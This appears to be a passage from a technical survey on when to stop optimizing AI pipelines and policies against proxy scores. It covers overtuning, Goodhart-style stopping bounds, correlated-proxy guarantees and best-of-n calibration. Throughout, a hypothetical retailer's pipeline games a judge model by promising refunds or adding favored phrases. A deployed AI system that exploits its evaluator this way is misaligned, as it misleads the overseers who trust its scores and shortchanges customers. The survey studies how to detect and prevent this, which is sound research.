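Makarova and colleagues tested the rule by tuning two tree-based methods on 19 small datasets, with up to 200 rounds each. Compared with patience rules of 10, 30 and 50 rounds, it kept test performance steadier, but the time it saved varied more from problem to problem. In some runs, test error was lower when the rule stopped the search than at the end of the full budget.

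Developers who don't use cross-validation can set the tolerance themselves. In 200 runs of neural-network tuning with a tolerance of 0.01, the rule stopped every run, but 41 were still more than 0.01 from the best setting. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it stopped 112 runs, and 12 of those were more than 0.0001 away. The bound failed in about 10 to 20% of stopped runs, which seems acceptable for the computing time saved. The rule is used in practice, and OptunaHub's *Terminator Callback* offers a version for the tuning library Optuna.

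This approach would be much harder to apply to pipelines. The tree-based methods had three and nine hyperparameters, nearly all of them numbers, so a statistical model could estimate the scores of untried settings from nearby ones. There is no obvious way to measure how close two prompts or pieces of code are. Shang and colleagues fit a model that predicts a new workflow's score from numerical representations of its parents' text, but note that its uncertainty term is not a calibrated confidence interval. A bound based on that term could easily fail to allow for a gain like the one in WirelessAgent++, where an edit that introduced an arithmetic check added 18 points when only the starting workflow had a score.

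### How often a search tunes too long

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how much test performance is lost by searching too long against a noisy score. The leader at any point in a search is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader up to that point. If successive leaders had test errors of 20%, 16% and 18%, overtuning is 2 points. The search had gained 4 points at its best and then lost half of them, so relative overtuning is 0.5. Relative overtuning above 1 means the final setting is worse than the first one tried, which Schneider and colleagues call severe.

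A large gap between validation and test scores is not overtuning if the test score of each new leader keeps improving.

In a reanalysis of seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test scores, about 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, 70% had lost less than a tenth of their best gain, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

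These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs whose test score never improved by more than 0.001, because dividing by such a small gain makes the ratio meaningless. Severe cases in the other runs therefore make up about 6% of all runs. But some of the omitted runs may also have ended below their starting point, so the overall share of searches that did harm could be higher or lower than 10%.

To find out what drives overtuning, they examined 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. In their fitted statistical model, the odds of overtuning more than double over roughly the first three-quarters of a search and then level off. CatBoost, a flexible tree-based method, had about five times the odds of a simple linear one. Better measurement helped, as the coefficients of the model show:

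| Change in how the search measures settings | Odds of any overtuning | Typical relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| 1,000 data points instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 data points instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |

Repeated cross-validation trains 25 models for each setting instead of one, which multiplies the odds of overtuning by 0.62. That would lower a 50% chance to 38%.

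Early stopping helped less, with the rule from Makarova and colleagues reducing overtuning by about a quarter where it occurred. Schneider and colleagues could test the rule only in runs that already used cross-validation and Bayesian optimization, where overtuning was fairly mild. They also suggest that the rule may stop the search before it finds better settings, and that the rule's estimate of the noise is unreliable.

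Other remedies change which setting the search returns. In 1997, Ng proposed estimating how many candidates a search can compare before it overfits, and then picking one from below the very top of the ranking. According to Schneider and colleagues, this works well with noisy scores but is too cautious with cleaner ones, and it requires independently drawn candidates, which rules out a search such as GEPA. Another remedy is to set aside separate data for the final choice, but one large study found that this made results worse because it left less data for the search.

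A more recent study suggests that a search can keep improving on average despite overfitting. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, Witting, Yan and Viering (2026) simulated searches over 3,623 configurations of 23 algorithms, using recorded results on 51 tasks. They chose configurations by validation score, measured them on separate test data, and observed "some diverging" between validation and test results over 200 evaluations. Yet one of their methods needed 149 evaluations to reach a test result that another reached in 73. The slower method's average test performance was therefore still improving late in the search, and stopping it early would have given a worse average result. This is compatible with severe overtuning in a minority of runs, because an average can keep improving while some searches get worse.

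### More test cases or more candidates

With a fixed budget, measuring each candidate more precisely means testing fewer candidates. If two pipelines disagree on a tenth of all messages, the retailer needs about 4,000 messages for a true difference of 1 point to be twice its standard error. Few pipeline searches have the budget to test every candidate on that many messages.

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared several ways of using a budget of 1,500 evaluations. With a validation set of 100 to 200 tasks, GEPA can fully validate only about 7 to 13 candidates. Smaller validation sets consistently gave better results at this budget, for both GEPA and a simpler hill-climbing search, because they let the search test more candidates.

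Their own system has no validation set. In each round, three agents attempt the same 20 randomly drawn tasks, and the system updates each agent's chess-style rating. An agent that is truly 1 point better than the others wins only about 45% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. The ratings accumulate this weak evidence over about 21 rounds. The system beat both rivals on three of four benchmarks.

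Schneider and colleagues show that a noisier score causes more overtuning in hyperparameter tuning, but a search can lose more by trying too few candidates than it gains by measuring them well. A sensible compromise may be to search with small samples and then score a few finalists on a large fresh one. Sample size also limits which stopping rules make sense. On 20 tasks, one more success raises the score by 5 points, so five rounds without a new record are weak evidence that the search has stopped improving.

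### Which score the rule watches

The score used to decide when to stop can differ from the score used to pick the winner. Apicella and colleagues trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image datasets. For the validation measure, they tried three loss functions, which account for how confident each prediction is, and the metric they ultimately cared about, such as accuracy. For each measure, they compared the version selected on validation data with the version from the whole run that did best on test data.

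No measure was best throughout. When training always ran to the end, selecting by the target metric often did at least as well as selecting by a loss. But when a patience rule used the same measure to decide when to stop, the ranking of the measures changed substantially, and the target metric could leave larger gaps.

This is likely because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips from wrong to right or back. While the network is still improving, accuracy can stay flat for enough passes to reach the patience limit and stop training. Hines and Hines describe the same problem in training search engines to rank documents, where a ranking metric may not change while the smoother loss behind it keeps improving.

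The retailer has a similar choice between a pass rate and the judge model's average mark on a scale from 0 to 1. If an edit improves many replies a little without turning any failure into a pass, only the average mark will rise. The retailer might therefore do better to use the average mark to decide when to stop and the pass rate to choose the winner, although Apicella and colleagues studied model training, not pipelines.

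### What happens when the metric is wrong

All of these rules count a gain as real once it is too large to be noise. Suppose the edit that makes the pipeline promise every unhappy customer a refund turns 18 of the retailer's failing messages into passes and breaks two. The test statistic is then 12.8, far above the threshold of 3.84. The evidence for this edit is much stronger than for the honest edit, which fixed nine messages and broke four, and the gain would also appear on fresh messages.

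A patience rule resets its count whenever an edit raises the score, even if the edit only exploits the judge model. If the judge model rewards certain phrases and each edit adds another one, the score will keep rising until no such phrases are left to add. The rule will then stop the search at about the worst time, after it has exploited the judge model as far as it can.

The bound from Makarova and colleagues fails for a similar reason. The inequality still holds if "true error" means the share of customers' problems left unsolved, but ε then has to cover the judge model's mistakes as well as the noise. If the judge model overrates the refund pipeline by 30 points, ε is at least 30, and the guarantee is no better than 60 points. The rule estimates ε from the variation between parts of the data, so the estimate leaves out any mistake that the judge model makes equally in every part.

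More test cases can make the problem worse. An exploit that works on 2% of messages is usually too small to detect above the noise of a 100-message validation set. With 10,000 messages, the standard error falls from 4.6 points to 0.46. The search can then select that exploit reliably, and a rule that stops the search when gains fall within the noise will let it run longer.

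## Stopping from a bound on how wrong the proxy can be

To protect against a wrong metric, a stopping rule needs some limit on how wrong the metric can be. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping point from such a limit and prove that true reward can't fall before it, provided the limit is correct. They work in small simulated worlds, where a researcher can calculate nearly everything. Pipelines are much messier, but an operator would need to know the same kind of limit to apply the argument there.

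### Policies as points in a polytope

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state.

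The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

η(s, a) = sum over steps t of γᵗ × (probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t).

The policy's return, meaning its expected total discounted reward, is then a weighted sum:

J = sum over all s and a of η(s, a) × R(s, a).

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and the points for all policies fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never randomize. Because return is linear in the coordinates, every reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest, and optimizing means moving in that direction within the polytope.

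Part of a reward function may not affect the climb. For example, a bonus of 1 for every action raises all returns equally. Karwowski and colleagues remove such parts by projecting the reward vector onto the space that the polytope occupies. The angle between two reward functions is the angle between their projections. They rank all policies identically at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

### Why true reward can turn down

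Suppose the retailer's pipeline handles only one kind of message, a complaint from an unhappy customer, and can reply in three ways:

| Reply | Judge model's mark | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Apologize only | 0 | 0 |
| Look up the order | 0.8 | 1 |
| Promise a refund | 1 | 0.6 |

With one state and three actions, the polytope is a triangle with one corner per reply. The angle between the two columns of rewards is 34°. If the pipeline starts by giving each reply a third of the time, its average mark is 0.60 and its true quality is 0.53.

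The fastest way to raise the mark is to replace apologies with refund promises and order lookups in a two-to-one ratio. True quality also rises until no apologies are left, because both replacements are better than a bare apology. At that point, 44% of replies look up the order and 56% promise a refund, the average mark is 0.91, and true quality is 0.78.

The share of apologies has reached zero and can't go lower, so the path turns to follow that side of the triangle. From there, only replacing lookups with refund promises raises the mark further. By the end, every reply promises a refund, the mark is 1, and true quality has dropped to 0.60.

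In larger problems the path hits one face after another. Karwowski and colleagues show that with steepest ascent, which always takes the direction of fastest increase, the proxy gain per unit of movement never rises from one stretch to the next. The path keeps turning further from the proxy's own direction, and each turn risks moving against true reward. Whether true reward keeps rising after a turn depends on the angle between the two rewards and the angle at which the path meets the face.

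### The stopping rule

Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. The rule is to stop at the current policy if, for the next step,

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy vector).

Dividing both sides by the length of the projected proxy vector gives a normalized gain equal to cos α, where α is the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction can be up to θ from the proxy's, so it can be up to α + θ from the step. The step would lower some possible true reward if α + θ exceeds 90°, which happens exactly when cos α is less than sin θ.

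With θ = 30°, the threshold is 0.5. If three successive steps have normalized gains of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45, their angles to the proxy are about 26°, 46° and 63°. Adding 30° gives 56°, 76° and 93°, so the search should stop before the third step and return the policy it had after two. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the theorem and its proof support the rule as given here.)

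No possible true reward falls at any step up to the stopping point. If the normalized gains keep decreasing, which Karwowski and colleagues call concavity, every later step also fails the test. The rule therefore stops at the last policy on the path with this guarantee, and in that sense it is worst-case optimal.

Karwowski and colleagues claim something stronger, that the policy returned has the highest worst-case return anywhere on the path. This holds if the path keeps bending the same way, but it isn't true in general. The guaranteed improvement in true reward since the start is

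cos θ × (movement along the proxy's direction) − sin θ × (movement sideways),

if the projected true reward has length 1. Suppose each of the three steps above also has length 1, and the first two drift to the same side. The guaranteed improvement after two steps is 0.81. A third step that drifts further the same way lowers it to 0.75, so stopping is right. But a third step that drifts back the other way raises it to 1.65, and the rule would have stopped too soon even for someone who cared only about the worst case.

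The same expression can also replace the stopping rule. Instead of following one path and deciding where to leave it, the operator can search all policies for the one that maximizes

(proxy return) − tan θ × (length of the projected proxy vector) × (movement sideways).

Karwowski and colleagues prove that any local maximum of this objective is also a global one, so a search can't get stuck at a worse one. In the retailer's triangle, if sideways movement is measured from the starting mix, the best policy is the same 44% and 56% mix at which the stopping rule halts. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) studies a similar problem, in which the true reward can lie anywhere within a fixed distance of the proxy instead of within a fixed angle. Optimizing for the worst case then means penalizing the length of the occupancy vector, which favors policies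 that spread their actions widely.

### What stopping cost in the experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid mazes, a walk beside a cliff, decision trees and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by blending it with a second random reward. They raised the optimization pressure in stages, from nearly random behavior to full optimization of the proxy.

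True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to cause bigger drops and earlier peaks. The number of states made no significant difference. The stopping rule eliminated the drop in every case, although numerical errors left 320 runs without a result.

The rule had a large cost in true reward, compared with optimizing the proxy fully:

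| Environment | Average loss from stopping | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 42 to 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36 to 37% | 62% |
| Grid | 29 to 31% | 21 to 22% | 21% |
| Decision tree | 20 to 21% | 9 to 10% | 49% |
| Random world | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

Where the table gives a range, the two ends come from two ways of applying optimization pressure. The average loss, weighted by the number of runs, is about 26%. Always optimizing fully would therefore have given more true reward on average, because four-fifths of the runs had no drop to avoid.

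Stopping often lost reward even in runs where true reward did drop. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs, and on that line stopping lost 39% of true reward when the drop was tiny and made no difference when the drop was about 21% of the attainable range. The line explains less than a quarter of the variation, so individual runs differed widely. These losses also occurred under favorable conditions, since the researchers had generated both rewards and knew the angle between them. They recommend the method mainly when avoiding a decline is essential.

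### The objection that it stops too early to be useful

Critics of the rule might say that nearly any progress on the proxy will eventually hurt some conceivable true reward. For example, an agent learning a video game might be trained on a proxy that rewards moving right. As the character first learns to leave its starting point, it becomes more likely to fall into the first pit. A true reward for falling into pits would therefore rise at first, then drop once the agent learned to jump. If that true reward were possible, ruling out any drop would require stopping training before the character cleared the first obstacle.

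This objection to the theorem isn't quite right, because the rule covers only rewards within θ of the proxy across all states and actions, not every reward that improves early on. A reward for falling into pits differs from the proxy on everything beyond the pit, so a small θ excludes it.

But a small θ is a very strong claim, and even then the rule may permit few steps. Take a problem with one state, in which the proxy gives +1 to half of the possible actions and −1 to the rest. Suppose a step changes the policy's probabilities for only a share s of the actions. The proxy gain is at most the distance moved times the square root of the number of actions affected. Dividing by that distance and by the length of the proxy vector, which is the square root of the total number of actions, gives a normalized gain of at most √s. A step that affects 1% of the actions therefore has a normalized gain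 of at most 0.1, so the rule permits it only if θ is below 6°. With θ = 30°, a step has to affect at least a quarter of all possible actions. If each possible reply counts as an action, a prompt edit about refunds affects a minute share of them.

A related problem is that the angle weights every action in every state equally. The judge model may agree closely with the retailer about ordinary replies, but the angle also covers replies that no pipeline has written, and nobody has checked whether the two agree on those. Most exploits come from proxies that look accurate on familiar behavior and fail elsewhere. A realistic θ for such a proxy might be close to 90°, and the rule would then stop at the first step that isn't directly along the proxy's direction.

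### Choosing the angle

If θ is too high, the search stops sooner than necessary but still avoids a decline. If θ is too low, the guarantee is void, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be as bad as with no rule. In the retailer's triangle, the true angle is 34°, but an operator who believed it was 10° would use a threshold of 0.17. The normalized gain along the side is 0.19, which exceeds that threshold, so the path would continue until every reply promised a refund.

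Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the method and the amount of data used to learn the proxy, or directly, with a costly source of true scores such as expert judgment. For the direct method, they cite Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), whose paper *STARC* introduces a family of distances between reward functions that includes this angle, up to a constant factor. To calculate one, a researcher removes the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, scales what remains to a standard length, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other.

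They also explain why ordinary accuracy tests can't supply this number. A test set shows that a proxy is accurate for one distribution of behavior, but optimization changes that distribution. If the retailer finds that the judge model agrees with experts on 95% of last month's replies, it has learned little about θ.

The search can continue past the stopping point if the operator obtains a more accurate proxy, with a smaller θ, whenever a step fails the test. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if θ eventually shrinks to zero, this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward. The operator can then use the stopping rule to decide when more information is worth collecting, which seems a better use for it than ending the search for good.

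### Measuring the error where the starting policy goes

Later work has mostly replaced the angle with a quantity that gives more weight to ordinary behavior. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under behavior they can imagine. In traffic control, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. But in many realistic cases, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so its error can't be bounded across all states.

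Laidlaw and colleagues assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r over the states and actions that a starting policy visits. The proxy can still be very wrong in places this policy rarely reaches, so they penalize a new policy for moving away from it. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy takes each action in each state. χ² is calculated by dividing the new policy's frequency for each state and action by the starting policy's, subtracting 1, squaring the result, and averaging over the starting policy's behavior. They prove that the penalized objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

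Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case over all true rewards with correlation r. If G is the proxy gain, and both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

true improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

This is the guaranteed improvement from the stopping rule, except that each action is weighted by how often the starting policy takes it. With r = cos θ, the first term is the movement along the proxy's direction and the second is the movement perpendicular to it. The bound does not cover a policy that takes actions the starting policy never takes.

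Liu and colleagues trained policies on this worst-case objective in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and tomato watering, and in fine-tuning a language model. All five policies ended with higher true reward than the starting policy. An older method, from Laidlaw and colleagues, improved on the starting policy in four of the five tests and beat the worst-case method in three. In traffic, for example, where the score is a penalty and so closer to zero is better, the starting policy scored −1,004, the worst-case method −750 and the older method −666. However, the comparison favored the older method, because its setting was chosen using the true reward.

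The formal guarantee explains little of this success. The starting policy scores zero on the worst-case measure because its reward and behaviour haven't changed. In the traffic, pandemic, blood-sugar and tomato tests, the worst-case policies all scored below zero, so the bound couldn't rule out that they were worse than the starting policy. By that standard the training had gone too far, even though true reward had improved.

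The results were also sensitive to the choice of r. In the tomato test, the starting policy had a true reward of 5.96, and training with r = 0.4 raised it to 8.24, but training with r = 0.7 lowered it to 0.16. The most cautious setting, r = 0.1, was no safer and ended at 0.13, even though a cautious objective should keep the policy near its start. Errors in estimating the occupancy measures may be responsible, since the method relies on a separate neural network for that.

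### A version for pipelines

The bound applies exactly to best-of-n over independently proposed pipelines. Choosing a pipeline is then a single action, and the starting policy is to deploy a random proposal. From the density of the winner's percentile, n·uⁿ⁻¹, it follows that

χ² = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1).

If the marks are normally distributed, G is the average of the highest of n draws from a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 5 points in true quality among the proposals, the changes relative to a random proposal are:

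| Pipelines tried | Guaranteed change if r = 0.9 | Guaranteed change if r = 0.99 | Expected change if r = 0.9 and the errors are ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.3 | +2.7 | +2.5 |
| 8 | +4.0 | +6.3 | +6.4 |
| 50 | +0.6 | +8.0 | +10.1 |
| 100 | −3.0 | +7.8 | +11.3 |

For r = 0.9, the guarantee is highest at 8 pipelines, and by 100 the retailer can't rule out an average loss of 3 points. For r = 0.99, it is highest at about 50. The retailer can therefore set a stopping point from r alone, without any true scores from the search itself.

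If the judge model's errors are harmless noise, stopping at 8 pipelines gives up almost 5 points compared with trying 100, as the last column shows. The bound can't distinguish noise from exploits, because both lower r. In the earlier example, where the judge model marked only 100 messages per pipeline, noise alone reduced r to 0.71. The guarantee would then be highest at three pipelines. Marking more messages would raise r and justify a longer search.

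Searches such as GEPA, in which each candidate builds on earlier ones, need a direct measure of how far behavior has moved. Edit counts are a poor substitute because an edit's size is a poor guide to its effect, and Wahi adds that a limit on edits per round doesn't limit their total. If the judge model's error on any single output lies within a range of width M, moving d nats of KL divergence from the starting behavior changes the proxy gap by at most M × √(d/2). With M = 1, keeping that change below 10 points means staying within 0.02 nats. Choosing the better of two proposals can produce about ten times that much divergence.

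*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the typical error instead of the largest. The bound uses σ, the standard deviation of the error under a reference policy. For any two policies whose χ² divergence from the reference is at most C, the gap between true and proxy return differs by at most 2σ√C. This bound is more useful for a judge model that is usually nearly right, but χ² divergence, like KL divergence, is infinite for a pipeline that writes replies the original never could.

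The retailer might run the old and new pipelines on the same test messages, sort the replies into a few kinds, such as lookups and refund promises, and compare how often each kind appears. These frequencies give a rough occupancy measure for each pipeline, and the distance between the two measures is finite. The method works only if true quality depends only on the kind of reply, so it would miss an exploit that the categories don't separate from other replies.

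The distance a policy has moved can be a poor guide to the proxy gap, even when it is measured perfectly. Wahi gives an example with three possible outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. A policy that moves 0.28 nats away from that output never has a larger proxy gap than it started with, while one that moves only 0.013 nats toward it has a larger gap immediately. A bound on distance has to allow for movement toward overrated outputs, so it will often stop a search that is moving away from them.

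The test is valid for a step of any size, because the theorem of Karwowski and colleagues applies to any two policies. But gains from prompt edits don't decrease steadily, so a rule that stops at the first weak step could end the search just before a real improvement. When steps are very small, the gain and the distance are both small and noisy, which makes their ratio unreliable.

The retailer could avoid this by using the test as a filter. It would compare each candidate with the starting pipeline, reject any whose total gain is too small for the total distance moved, and continue the search. In the three-step example with θ = 30°, the third policy fails the step-by-step test. But its normalized gain measured from the start is 0.71 even if all three steps drift the same way, so it passes the filter. The guarantee is weaker, since true quality may have fallen from an earlier peak, but if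 θ is right, the returned pipeline is at least as good as the starting one.

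## Finding the peak with a limited number of true scores

Even a bound that uses an angle or a correlation needs some true scores, because nobody can estimate either number from the proxy alone. A team can also use true scores to locate the peak more directly. Suppose the retailer's senior staff can look up orders and judge whether a reply solved the customer's problem, but have time for only a few hundred replies. The retailer could use those labels before the search to work out how many candidates to try, or during it to check whether true quality has fallen.

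### Calibrating once with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best number of candidates, n, for best-of-n from a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. It ranks the outputs by proxy score, converts each rank to a percentile u between 0 and 1, and pairs that percentile with the output's true score r(u). It then looks for the n at which adding one more candidate would no longer improve true quality.

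As before, the winner's average true quality is the integral of r(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

integral from 0 to 1 of r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. With ten candidates, this boundary is near the 90th percentile. The weights on the two sides cancel, so adding a candidate helps only if outputs above the boundary are better, on a weighted average, than those below it. HedgeTune solves the equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number.

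In one artificial example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is an output's proxy-score percentile written as a fraction. True reward rises up to the 92nd percentile, then drops to zero at the top. The average under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), and HedgeTune finds its peak exactly. With rewards scaled so that the best possible output scores 1, this average rises from 0.19 with one candidate to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 by 80.

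Khalaf and colleagues also used the method on trained reward models. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model had written 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and an established reward model supplied the gold scores. As proxies, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. Overoptimization was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. In some runs, true reward fell as soon as a second candidate was added, so the best choice was n = 1.

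In a few runs, true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only with many candidates, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". The derivative is zero at the bottom of a dip as well as at a peak, so HedgeTune may return the worst n instead of the best. An operator should check that true quality is higher at the n it returns than on either side.

Instead of limiting n, an operator can make the selection less strict. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a large λ makes it nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n. In the experiment with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy scores were wrong only for the top 5% of responses. A well-chosen λ raised expected true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

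The retailer could do even better by using the curve r(u) to choose which percentile to deploy from. In the earlier example, where the top 1% of pipelines are worthless exploits, average true quality peaks at 0.81 with ten candidates. Trying many more pipelines and deploying one from the 98th percentile would give 0.98. Real exploits are unlikely to all fall above a single cutoff, but labels that are good enough to choose n will often be good enough to choose a percentile.

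### Too few labels at the top

The experiments had a gold score for every response, about ten million in all. The retailer has only a few hundred labels, and random sampling would put most of them on responses that best-of-n rarely selects. A random sample of 200 labels would include about two above the 99th percentile, but *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from that range.

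The loss of precision is easy to calculate. Because best-of-n weights each label by n·uⁿ⁻¹, M random labels are worth only about M(2n − 1)/n² equally weighted ones. With 200 labels and a success rate of about 70%:

| Candidates n | Labels effectively in use | Standard error of the estimated true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 | 5 points |
| 10 | 38 | 7 points |
| 64 | 6 | 18 points |
| 100 | 4 | 23 points |

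To get a standard error of 3 points at n = 64, the retailer would need to label about 7,500 randomly chosen replies. It could instead draw 64 replies, label only the one with the highest judge mark, and repeat this 233 times, which gives the same precision with 233 labels and about 15,000 marks. This is a good trade for single replies because a mark costs very little. Building 15,000 pipelines is impractical, so for whole pipelines the retailer would have to label many messages from the few highest-scoring pipelines.

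*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tests a similar idea for correcting the judge itself. A judge may agree with experts on typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones, which ordinary samples seldom include. The paper compares labels on ordinary samples with labels on "envelope" samples, designed to reach the overrated outputs. In clinical note writing and a controlled test of sycophancy, a judge recalibrated on ordinary samples still led to reward hacking, while recalibrating on envelope samples reduced it.

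A curve still rising at the end of the calibration sample is no evidence about larger searches. Gui and colleagues show that if two proxies differ only in the top share δ of outputs, and true quality lies between 0 and 1, their best-of-n results differ in true quality by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A flaw in the top thousandth can lower true quality by at most about 0.06 with 64 candidates, but by up to about 0.63 with 1,000.

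Calibration can still work with less data. Gui and colleagues took public data in which four language models each answered every prompt 32 times, on five tasks with checkable answers. They scored the answers with 13 reward models. For each of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, they used half of the data to check whether the four top-scoring answers were correct less often than an average answer. If so, they chose a limit on n from that half and tested it on the other half.

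Only six of the 65 pairs failed the test, all of them in code generation. For those six, the limit raised correctness by 9 points compared with always choosing from 32 answers. Over all 65 pairs, the gain was under 1 point. With one reward model, correctness peaked at two answers. With three others, any selection lowered correctness, with losses of 8 to 17 points by 32 answers. Soft best-of-n did about as well as the limit. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy predicted which pairs needed a limit about as well as the test did, so the retailer may not need a special test to find out whether it has a problem.

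The amount of labeling needed depends on the task. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends HedgeTune to choosing the weights in a combination of models, using a small calibration sample. According to the paper, when answers can be checked, one reference answer per question can replace a separate judgment of every output. Calibration on math problems therefore takes little labeling. The retailer can't do this, because whether a refund was due depends on the order.

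### When a calibration stops applying

A calibrated n holds only for the combination of proxy, proposer and task used to calibrate it. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues gave a reward model the same 256 answers to each of 500 math problems in different formats. When the input included the question, the best n was 64, with no significant decline by n = 256. When it contained only the answer, the best n was 4, and correctness fell by 6 points by n = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder while keeping the message format moved the best n to 96. The missing question can't explain the early peak by itself, and the change in chat format probably contributed. A retailer that edits its judge's prompt template should assume the old calibration no longer holds.

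GEPA's candidates also build on each other, so the formula for best-of-n doesn't apply to them. An operator could run one search well past its peak, measure true scores at every stage, and then stop later searches at the point where the peak occurred. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this practice for reinforcement learning. It trains a model without a KL penalty, plots the gold score until it starts to fall, and uses the turning point to constrain later training.

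One calibration search is poor evidence of where the peak is if quality drops in jumps. In the earlier example, each new candidate has a 1% chance of introducing the refund promise. A quarter of calibration searches would find it within the first 29 candidates, and another quarter would take more than 138. The retailer would need to average many such searches, all with true scores, to get a useful estimate.

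### A budget from the data behind the proxy

Aouad and colleagues set the budget before the search, from the amount of data used to train the proxy. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the optimized policy moves at most K nats from its starting point, their bound on the average gain in gold reward is

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant, so p determines how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Everything learned about any response is useful for every prompt when p = 1, but most of it is irrelevant to a given prompt when p is small.

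The part with K is the ceiling σ√(2·KL) from the discussion of best-of-n. The part with M comes from counting the responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so as far as anyone can tell, the others are average. No policy can therefore do better than the best of about 2pM draws from a bell curve, and the average of that maximum is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

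Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes close to the bound. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking of those responses. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of at most e^K relevant responses and returns the best one.

K should grow like log(pM), because a smaller K misses some of the possible gain and a larger K can't increase the maximum. Since best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, twice as many comparisons would justify trying twice as many candidates.

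Aouad and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict that true quality will decline as K grows, although they warn that a larger K risks overoptimization. Their proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of each gold reward given the data. Any policy's average gold reward then equals its average proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy further can't lower the average gold reward. True quality falls only when the proxy uses its data less well than this, as trained reward models evidently do.

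Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the n at which each proxy's gold gain was highest and plotted that gain against M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

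This is good evidence about the height of the peak but much weaker evidence about where to stop, because the researchers found each peak by looking at gold scores. They did not test how close to the peak they would get by stopping at log(pM).

It would be hard to try, because p has no known value for a real system. Suppose the retailer had trained its judge on 100 expert comparisons. Depending on p, the formula would recommend very different searches:

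| p | Budget log(1 + 2pM) | Independent candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 nats | about 545 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 nats | about 56 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 nats | about 7 |

Even with p = 1, the policy Aouad and colleagues construct is limited to about log √(2M), or 2.6 nats, which corresponds to 37 candidates instead of 545. The law is more useful for adjusting a budget the retailer has already calibrated than for setting an initial one.

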